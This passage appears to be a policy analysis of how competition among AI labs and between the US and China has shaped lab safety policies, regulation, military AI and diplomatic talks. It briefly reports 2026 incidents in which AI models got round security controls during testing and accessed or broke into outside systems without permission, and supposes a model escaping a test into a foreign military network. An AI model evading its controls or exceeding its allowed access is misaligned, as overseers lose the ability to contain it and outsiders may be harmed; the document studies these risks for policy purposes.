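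In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower these requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) listed the clause among the parts of the new framework that drew criticism.

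The reasoning behind the clause works fairly well for misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will use whichever system has the weakest safeguards, so stronger safeguards elsewhere prevent less harm. It works badly for loss of control, because each poorly controlled system can fail on its own. If two systems each have an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 per cent. The clause covers self-improving AI as well as weapons. The condition about overall risk should prevent this mistake, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition.

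Whenever OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are enough, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The clause's conditions don't apply to that judgement, so a careless release by another company could lower OpenAI's standard without any announcement.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its original policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with commitments that depend on what its competitors do. The last row of the table below follows from the other rows.

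| Situation when a highly capable model is near | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors at the frontier have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
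| Competitors are close and at least one has weak safety measures | No commitment to delay |

The last row of the table covers near-peers with a careless competitor. Anthropic's explanation for giving up its promise is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time*, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise because of competition it expected.

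In the same document, Anthropic promises less than it thinks is necessary. For AI that can automate the work of large research teams, it recommends that every developer be able to show that even groups backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its models. Anthropic itself promises only to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep central records of its AI development and publish risk reports with outside review. Part of the gap may exist because nobody yet knows how to provide such strong security. But Anthropic also says it cannot commit to the full recommendations alone, so by its own account competition explains some of the gap.

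In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says that Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments, though he credits it with admitting this openly. A revision in April 2026 softened the change. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the commitments do not cover. That leaves the decision to its managers at the time, who would be under the pressure the original promise was meant to guard against.

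### Shorter tests and looser requirements

OpenAI published its 2025 framework shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, as The Decoder noted. The *Financial Times* had reported that some testers got days to examine a new model, down from months. In the framework, OpenAI explains faster testing differently. It says it can now improve its models more often with less new training, so it needs automated tests that keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check them. Fewer days don't always mean less testing, but automated tests mainly find dangers that someone has already thought to test for, and people need time to discover the others.

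Anthropic also loosened some of its requirements. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, eight days before it released the first model that needed its ASL-3 security standard, it changed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated employees acting alone. Previously the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

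Anthropic gave reasons unrelated to competition for both changes. It said that the shorter interval had made its teams put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones, and that few employees could steal a model. These reasons are plausible, although the timing of the May change gives some reason for doubt. Other revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. The small changes are therefore weaker evidence of erosion than the rules that mention competitors directly.

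### China as a reason not to regulate

Governments can also cut safeguards by declining to require them. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and that authoritarian governments had used stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces. In May, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that the country would lose to China without it. Despite this argument, the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

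Abiri argues that sacrificing safety regulation makes sense only if deregulation creates a lasting lead, regulation slows developers down, and racing without safeguards makes a country more secure. He considers all three assumptions false. As evidence against a lasting lead, he cites the narrowing gap between American and Chinese chatbots in public ratings. Even a seven-month lead is short compared with the years a country might go without a safety law.

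The evidence that regulation does not slow developers is less convincing. Much of the research is on environmental regulation, which has generally had small effects on competitiveness. A pollution limit for a car factory is a poor guide to a rule that stops a company from training its next model. People who want AI to advance more slowly want rules that cause delay, so they can't also rely on the claim that good rules cause almost no delay.

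Abiri's best argument, on security, is that AI spreads quickly, so a country that removes safeguards from its own models may also be arming its enemies. He expects removing safeguards to help with cyberattacks and disinformation first, then with biological weapons, and eventually to leave countries with AI that nobody can control. If China's companies also removed their safeguards, each country would face the other's unsafe systems as well as its own.

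The opposing view is that falling behind would be worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, though he also thinks building it too fast is reckless. This argument holds even if no lead lasts, because a country may need to keep up just to defend itself against a rival's cyber weapons. A one-year delay would turn a seven-month lead into a five-month lag.

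Which danger is greater depends on the rule. Two weeks of testing before a release uses up little of a seven-month lead and might prevent a serious accident, so Abiri is probably right about rules of that kind. A long halt by one country is harder to defend if its leaders believe that a few months could decide a war. Advocates of deregulation often treat the two as equal sacrifices. The proposed ban on state laws, for instance, would have covered rules that cause short delays as well as those that cause long ones.

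### Pauses and delays in 2026

Several companies paused or delayed work on AI models in 2026 after models got round security controls during training or testing and accessed systems without permission. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most powerful models to work on safety. OpenAI later said this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. OpenAI also shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic halted some evaluations and training environments, and Meta delayed a model.

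People in the industry also began asking for a slower pace. AI company staff issued a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei argued in his September essay that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He blamed commercial incentives for worsening the risks.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to make it behave as intended. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*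 (2026).

In discussing the delay, Amodei noted that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor and about an eighth to a quarter of a 6 to 12 month lead over Chinese models.

With competitors that close, Anthropic's February commitments would probably not have required the delay. Anthropic was therefore more careful than its policy required, which is evidence against reading the policy as a plan to race regardless. But its restraint was limited, since smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic presented its measures as experiments and did not promise to keep them.

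Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as a small first step towards preventing AI from building its own successors without people. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, with an exception for safety work.

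Repeated waits could set a company back more than a single delay. If a company trained two such models a year and lost the whole waiting period each time, a 14-day wait would set it back four weeks a year, so a seven-month lead would last more than seven years. Waits of 60 to 90 days would use up the same lead in about 14 to 21 months. The actual loss would be smaller because other work could continue, and because a rival that mostly copies the leader would have less to copy.

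OpenAI published its own proposals on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It suggested limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence, raising the limits as safety methods improved, and requiring proof of adequate safeguards at each new level of capability. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it and lose human control.

Earlier in November, despite its caution in September, OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity, according to a headline on Yicai. Critical is the highest risk category in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which requires the company to halt development of such models until it has specified suitable safeguards. The launch complied with the framework if OpenAI had specified them by then.

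### What the companies' motives might be

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its statements are. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave up time while competitors could keep working, which is hard to explain if they cared only about speed. But safety work can also protect a business. Anthropic spent part of its delay securing its model weights, which a company would want to do anyway if it expected competitors to steal its models. Anthropic had also raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing on 19 November, according to UA.News, so a serious accident would now hurt many more shareholders.

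A call for regulation can also help the company that makes it. If Anthropic slows down alone, it loses ground to OpenAI and Google, but a law could slow all three. Amodei says voluntary measures are not enough because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. His proposed law would exempt smaller companies, which weakens the suspicion that he wants to keep new competitors out. Such a law would serve both the public and Anthropic, so his support for it does not show which matters more to him.

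Companies also have mixed motives when they explain why they loosened a policy. Anthropic's admission that competition had led it to drop its best-known promise is more believable because it was embarrassing. But blaming competitors was also more comfortable than saying that the promise had become too expensive.

Competition may sometimes improve safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei on what Amodei calls a race to the top. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In response, thezvi says that Anthropic has to build frontier models to compete this way, which pushes others to build them faster, and that even the best current practices are far from adequate. He adds that Anthropic sometimes does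 the right thing because it has no choice.

Amodei has a stake in the story he recalls, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that job applicants and customers can see. It should have less effect on how long internal tests run, which outsiders mostly can't see.

### Safety practice in China

China has more binding rules for AI than the US government does, but they mainly address other dangers. Since August 2023, any company whose generative AI could influence Chinese public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. A technical document from February 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". It requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. A model could pass these tests and still be good at breaking into foreign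 networks. A national standard on the same subject as the document took effect in November 2025.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments. They promised to test their models for dangers, set up safety teams and be more open, but did not promise to stop if a model became too dangerous. Independent evidence of how well they protect their models is limited. In tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The difference is too large to dismiss just because the testers work for a rival government.

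It is hard to say that competition eroded safety practice at Chinese companies, because they had no stricter practice before. Their weaker safeguards could result from a race to catch up, less money for safety work, or a government that worries more about political content. Whatever the cause, the difference matters for American companies because of Anthropic's policy. The policy's condition that all competitors be careful isn't met as long as a Chinese competitor is close and appears to have weak safety measures.

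China has also rejected proposals to slow down. A country that is behind has good reason to refuse a freeze, as the Soviet Union would have had before it caught up in missiles, so the refusal does not prove that China values speed above safety. Amodei wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while keeping US controls on chip exports. Chinese officials could easily see this as a request to slow down while the United States protects its lead.

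### Foreign rivals or domestic ones

American companies face competition from China and from one another, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and in March Google released Gemini 2.5, which competed directly with OpenAI's best models. OpenAI added its clause about rivals' safeguards in April, when both kinds of pressure had just increased, so the timing doesn't indicate which one mattered.

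China seems to feature more when the companies are asking for government help than when they are explaining their own rules. In March 2025, according to Abiri, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. The clause OpenAI added a month later refers only to "another frontier AI developer", and Anthropic's commitments refer to competitors without naming a country. The companies might have avoided naming China because any careless developer would create the same problem.

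American competitors are also closer, so they probably explain more of the daily pressure to release quickly. China matters more to the argument against stopping completely. If this is right, a law binding every American developer would remove much of that pressure without an agreement with Beijing, but companies would still resist rules that seemed likely to let China overtake them.

A better test would look for events that change one kind of competition while leaving the other alone.

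| Event | If rivalry with China drives safety decisions | If rivalry among American companies does |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese developer nearly catches up, while the order of American companies stays the same | Most American companies shorten their tests | Little change |
| One American company overtakes another, while China's lag stays the same | Little change | The overtaken company shortens its tests |
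| Chip controls set China back by several months | American companies become more careful | Little change |

The US rule on remote access to chips, announced in November 2026, could be the third event. If it slows Chinese developers during 2027, researchers could check whether American companies spend longer on testing. They would have to account for other changes during that period, especially new laws and the effects of the 2026 incidents.

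Models with downloadable weights allow another comparison. American downloadable models compete with strong Chinese ones, whereas the best American closed models compete mainly with each other. If rivalry with China is the main pressure, testing times should have fallen most for the downloadable models. Downloadable models also need different safeguards because a company cannot take them back after release, so the useful measure would be how testing times for each type changed over the years. Companies rarely publish those figures, but the outside evaluators Amodei wants to place inside every frontier developer, with access like an employee's, could collect them.

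## Military AI and the talks between Washington and Beijing

AI companies can compete fiercely without their governments being in an arms race. In his 2021 article "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory", Paul Scharre used the definition that scholars apply to earlier arms races, in which two countries' military spending or forces grow abnormally fast and each is reacting to the other. He concluded that military AI did not meet this definition. He cited an estimate that the US defence department spent about $5 billion on AI in 2020, less than 1 per cent of its budget, and he thought armed forces were adopting AI much as they had adopted computers. He still worried that competition might lead armed forces to rush unsafe systems into service or hand decisions to machines to keep up with a faster opponent.

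### Spending since 2021

China's official military budget grew by about 7 per cent in 2026, about the same as in previous years. American spending was growing more slowly until recently. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in 2024 American spending rose 5.7 per cent to $997 billion, while China's rose 7 per cent to $314 billion.

In January 2026 President Trump called for a military budget of $1.5 trillion in 2027, about 50 per cent more than the roughly $1 trillion planned for 2026. If Congress agreed, US military spending would grow by an average of more than 14 per cent a year over three years, even if it stayed flat in the other two. That would be well above Paul Diehl's threshold of 8 per cent, but growth in China's official figures remains just below it.

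Money for autonomous weapons is growing faster than the budget as a whole. The defence department asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, the first year in which its budget listed them separately, and for several times as much in 2027. Private investment is growing too. In a Chatham House paper on how defence investment could change the AI race, Bego (2026) reports that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. All private investment in defence came to over $48 billion in 2025. That is less than a sixth of the $300 billion or more that large American technology companies spent that year on data centres and other infrastructure, mostly for civilian customers.

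It is harder to show that the United States and China are reacting to each other. Bego attributes much of the investment to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which led governments to spend more and showed what cheap drones and commercial technology can do in battle. Trump said his proposed $1.5 trillion budget would keep the country safe "regardless of foe".

His remarks about AI are more competitive. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him telling reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for all AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with Beijing, said the United States was ahead in the AI race and had to stay ahead.

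Chinese leaders seem to see the contest differently. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing sees several AI races and cares most about spreading AI through its economy. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, thinks China is less focused than the United States on human-level AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department, suspects that China is presenting a constraint as a choice, since its leading developers complain that they lack computing power. If he is right, China would race harder once it had more chips.

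The United States is therefore building up military AI unusually fast and China is building it up steadily, but the evidence that each is driving the other is incomplete, so the buildup does not meet Scharre's test for an arms race. But spending is a weaker test for AI than it was for battleships because, as Bego notes, armed forces also adapt commercial language models for intelligence analysis, command and targeting.

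### The American push for speed

Pete Hegseth, who runs what the administration now calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy in January 2026. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how reliably a system does what its makers and users intend. He told officials to get the newest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. He also set up a board that can waive department rules, though not laws, that delay AI projects.

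This is the clearest support so far for the claim that rivalry pushes AI into military use too early, because Hegseth openly accepted less reliable systems in exchange for speed, but it is only evidence of intentions. Thirty days may be enough for a model that summarises documents, which is how many staff will use it, and an office is a sensible place to discover its faults. The deadline matters more for another of the strategy's projects, which would use AI agents in battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. A month leaves little time to find out how such a system behaves when an enemy tries to deceive it.

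In September Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. A 2023 department directive requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets, and a later secretary can rewrite it. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June that would put human accountability into law, but Frudd reports that Congress had passed neither by late November.

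### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also required new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose models the department already used on classified networks, insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Dario Amodei said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The department replied that it had no interest in either use, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

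Anthropic refused to back down. In late February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label normally used for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it contained similar limits. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures against Anthropic while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

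The dispute shows that one careful supplier can do little by itself. Anthropic made the practical objection that the technology wasn't ready, but the government could turn to a competitor. OpenAI's limits may protect against the same misuse. But the penalty gave every other supplier a reason to settle such disagreements quietly or avoid raising them.

### China's plans and purchases

Chinese strategists expect "intelligentised" warfare, in which the side that understands the battlefield and makes decisions fastest wins. Liao, whose warnings are quoted below, says the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants AI so that it can act before its opponents do. Hegseth reasons similarly, and each country can cite the other's ambitions to justify its own.

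Procurement records give some idea of what the PLA buys. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. That was less than the estimate Scharre used for the United States, but of the same order of magnitude. A later CSET study found more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024, many of them to companies and universities outside the traditional defence industry. In 2025 Reuters reported that the state arms company Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's models to drive itself in support of combat operations.

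Contract notices show what an army wants, and sellers exaggerate what their products can do. Chinese experts are also less confident than official slogans suggest. When Sam Bresnick of CSET read 64 Chinese journal articles on military AI, he found authors worried about poor data, weak networks and systems that commanders could not trust. Some feared that AI would make escalation harder to control. These authors could be useful partners in negotiations if their government let them take part.

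### AI in current wars

Armed forces already rely on AI in combat, mostly to find targets and steer drones. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that an Israeli system called Lavender had listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told him they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name, although they knew the system was wrong about a tenth of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts had to check every target independently.

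Russia and Ukraine jam the radio links that pilots use to fly drones. Ukrainian companies have responded with drones that can follow a target by themselves for the last part of the flight, once a pilot has chosen the target. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Commanders whose drones usually miss will be tempted to accept more autonomy, even without a general policy in favour of it.

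During the 2026 American campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, who was in charge, said AI tools helped his staff sift through huge amounts of data in seconds, and that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. In both Gaza and Iran, one side had far better technology than its opponent. A mistaken strike by that side killed people but was unlikely to provoke an attack on its own capital or nuclear forces. The same mistake between the United States and China could be much more dangerous.

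### Speed and misread signals

Kitsch Liao, who works on China at the Atlantic Council in Washington, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that people still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Such scenarios differ a good deal in their likelihood and in what could prevent them.

Miles Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems react faster than governments can. If one side's staff takes ten minutes to approve a response and the other side's software takes one, the slower side has a reason to remove people from the process. Once both sides have done so, their systems can make 60 moves, one a minute, in the hour a government might need to assemble its leaders. Something similar happened on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9 per cent and most of the way back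 up within about half an hour. Stock exchanges can stop trading when this happens, but no outside authority can stop two armies in the same way.

There is little direct evidence from war that the speed of autonomous systems causes unintended escalation. It did in a RAND wargame published in 2020, but that was one game. Planning by computer also doesn't make ships and troops move faster. The danger is greatest in cyber operations and missile defence, where machines already have to react within seconds.

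Governments can also mistake a machine's unintended action for a deliberate signal. Suppose a Chinese naval drone turns towards an American ship because of a software fault. The American captain would have to guess whether Beijing ordered it, and the Chinese government might not know what happened either. AI agents could cause the same confusion in cyberspace. In 2026 American models broke into outside systems during tests. If one had entered a Chinese military network, Beijing would have had trouble telling the accident from an attack.

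Drones may also make confrontations less dangerous, since nobody dies when one is lost. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought killing people over an unmanned aircraft would be disproportionate. In wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players also retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing an aircraft with a crew. However, governments may send drones on riskier missions for the same reason, so incidents could become more frequent but milder.

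### Trust in machines and fear for nuclear forces

A person who approves a machine's recommendation doesn't necessarily check it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The system had misidentified the jets as threats, and crews had only moments to overrule it. Liao expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on machine recommendations in the same way unless governments specify which decisions people must make.

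Training should help, but a little knowledge may make things worse. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 people in nine countries on an aircraft identification task. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew slightly more trusted it too much, and those with the most experience used it more sensibly. The participants were ordinary adults, so the result may not apply to officers. If it does, a rapid rollout would put many soldiers in the overconfident group at once.

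Even a very accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose a system detects every real attack, gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and faces a real attack on one day in 100,000. Over 100,000 days, it would raise about 100 false alarms and detect one real attack. An officer who trusted its alarms because it was right on 99.9 per cent of days would be trusting a false alarm about 99 per cent of the time.

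Even AI that works correctly could cause a crisis by making a country fear that its nuclear weapons are no longer safe from attack. A government that believed a rival could track its mobile missiles might scatter them, put them on higher alert or plan to launch as soon as it detected an attack. Each step would protect the missiles but leave less time to discover a false alarm. The rival might also see the missiles moving and expect an attack.

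Nuclear powers respond to such fears. Since about 2020 China has built more than 300 new missile silos, and the Pentagon believes it is preparing to be able to launch on warning. But American missile defences and accurate conventional missiles could explain these moves without AI. James Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes also apply, though a frightened government might not share them. It would also have no treaty limits to reassure it, because New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Gulf News, *'No winners in nuclear war'*).

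### When better information calms a crisis

AI could also give leaders more time and better evidence. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Asia. If AI cut the time needed to assess a warning from 15 minutes to 5, a president would have 10 more minutes to decide, provided the deadline stayed the same.

Better intelligence calmed American fears in 1961. For several years politicians in Washington had warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Photographs from the first spy satellites then helped convince American analysts that it had no more than about 25 launchers, far fewer than they had feared. But the American government publicly announced that it knew how weak the Soviet force was, and many historians think the resulting Soviet insecurity was one reason Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year.

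Information about a rival's weakness can reassure one side and alarm the other. AI that helps both governments recognise an accident or a false alarm should make a crisis safer, but if it helps one of them find the other's missiles, it probably makes a crisis more dangerous, even when the information is accurate.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments have discussed these dangers on and off since Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023. Officials held the first talks in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls. Sullivan said that Beijing naturally suspects a trap when Washington proposes limits on any capability.

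The accord of November 2024 was narrower and more successful. Meeting in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording covers only the decision to use the weapons, although some accounts describe it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. AI could still analyse a missile warning, recommend a target or search for the other side's submarines. Neither country gave up much, since neither was known to want a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself. Even so, it was the first limit on military AI that the two leaders had agreed on.

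Contact between the two armed forces broke down again within days. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) reports that it was the first such breakdown in a year. Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. It had also suspended military communications in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited the island. Both times, a dispute over Taiwan, the most likely cause of a war between the two countries, stopped talks that could help prevent one.

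### A dialogue led by trade officials

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic revealed a model called Mythos that could break into computer systems with unprecedented skill. The model alarmed officials in both capitals. At a summit in Beijing that May, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

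Both sides remained suspicious. Asia Times (2026) reported that summer that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. The Los Angeles Times suggested that Beijing might plead weakness to win concessions, and noted that Washington now believes the terms on which China joined the World Trade Organization put American companies at a disadvantage.

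Washington and Beijing held the first session in September, during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet again by November, and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to report.

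Two months later this was still unclear. Bessent said in November that the two governments were setting up direct channels for timely warnings and had begun work on a new round of talks, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By 4 December, neither government had announced that the November session had taken place.

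An incident channel could still be useful. If an American model escaped from a test and entered a Chinese network, a quick call from Washington might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. The call would work only if Beijing believed the escape was an accident, and a government that really was attacking would also claim that. Sharing technical evidence would help, but it might also reveal how the model works. Governments could build some credibility by reporting small incidents before they need the channel for a large one.

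### Military talks on a separate track

Defence officials are working separately on crisis communication. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the two governments agreed in September to speed up a memorandum on preventing and managing crises. Officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for what Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) calls the working group's fourth meeting. The Chinese defence ministry said they discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. According to the American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), they also considered additional channels for managing a crisis. Neither government mentioned AI.

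Naval officers met in Shanghai later that month to review the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they also agreed on topics for 2027. The encounter rules could reduce the danger from a drone that strays towards a foreign ship, if the two navies applied them to uncrewed vessels.

Treasury and commerce officials discuss AI and military officers discuss crises, but there is no public sign that either group is working out how armed forces should use AI. The trade talks have the advantage of having survived many quarrels, but trade officials are badly placed to decide how long an officer should have to review a target.

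### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

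VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. His remarks are compatible with Bessent's account, but they are more general and don't mention the armed forces. The two governments will have no shared text to consult if they later disagree about what their leaders promised.

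Bessent described the promise in two ways. He said people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that no major military operation should begin without a human being. Taken literally, the first statement would forbid the automatic guns that many warships use against incoming missiles. Under the second, a general could approve an invasion and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

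A rule requiring human involvement in strikes would be very difficult to verify. A drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and its owner can change the setting in software during a war. Someone who clicks "approve" after 20 seconds would also arguably satisfy the rule. Even if the two governments couldn't inspect each other, they could at least agree on how the rule should work in practice, for example how much information an officer must see before approving a strike.

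| Step | What is in writing | What the other side can check | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | A sentence in the published account of the meeting | Nothing | The decision to launch, but not AI advice |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Public announcements | Whether meetings take place and warnings arrive | Nothing |
| Military crisis memorandum | Still in preparation | Unknown | Nothing announced |
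| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | Nothing published | Nothing | Possibly some uses of AI, but not its development |

### Crisis management within a continuing race

So far the talks look much more like crisis management than the start of a settlement. Neither government has agreed to build less, train smaller models or delay any weapon. Bessent said competition would not affect the promise about human involvement. He also argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened its chip controls.

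Trump and Xi have both endorsed a relationship of "strategic stability", and in Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for it. In arms control, the phrase usually means that neither side gains by striking first. Liu (2026), who compared the two governments' accounts of the Beijing summit for the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that they meant different things by it. The three-way declaration that Trump and Xi signed with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen is also vague. It repeats that nobody can win a nuclear war, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it set no date for talks on nuclear risks and did not mention a treaty.

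Crisis management can come before a settlement, as it did for Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis. But in the same year they set up their hotline, they also banned nuclear tests above ground. The ban required both to give something up, and each could detect cheating by the other. Nothing in the AI talks yet resembles the test ban. A modest equivalent might be a promise not to use AI agents against each other's nuclear command networks. Both sides would give up a real military option, and each would have some chance of noticing a violation.

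The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a slow takeoff could easily outlast it. He and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will also have to decide what happens to a tariff truce that expires on 10 January.
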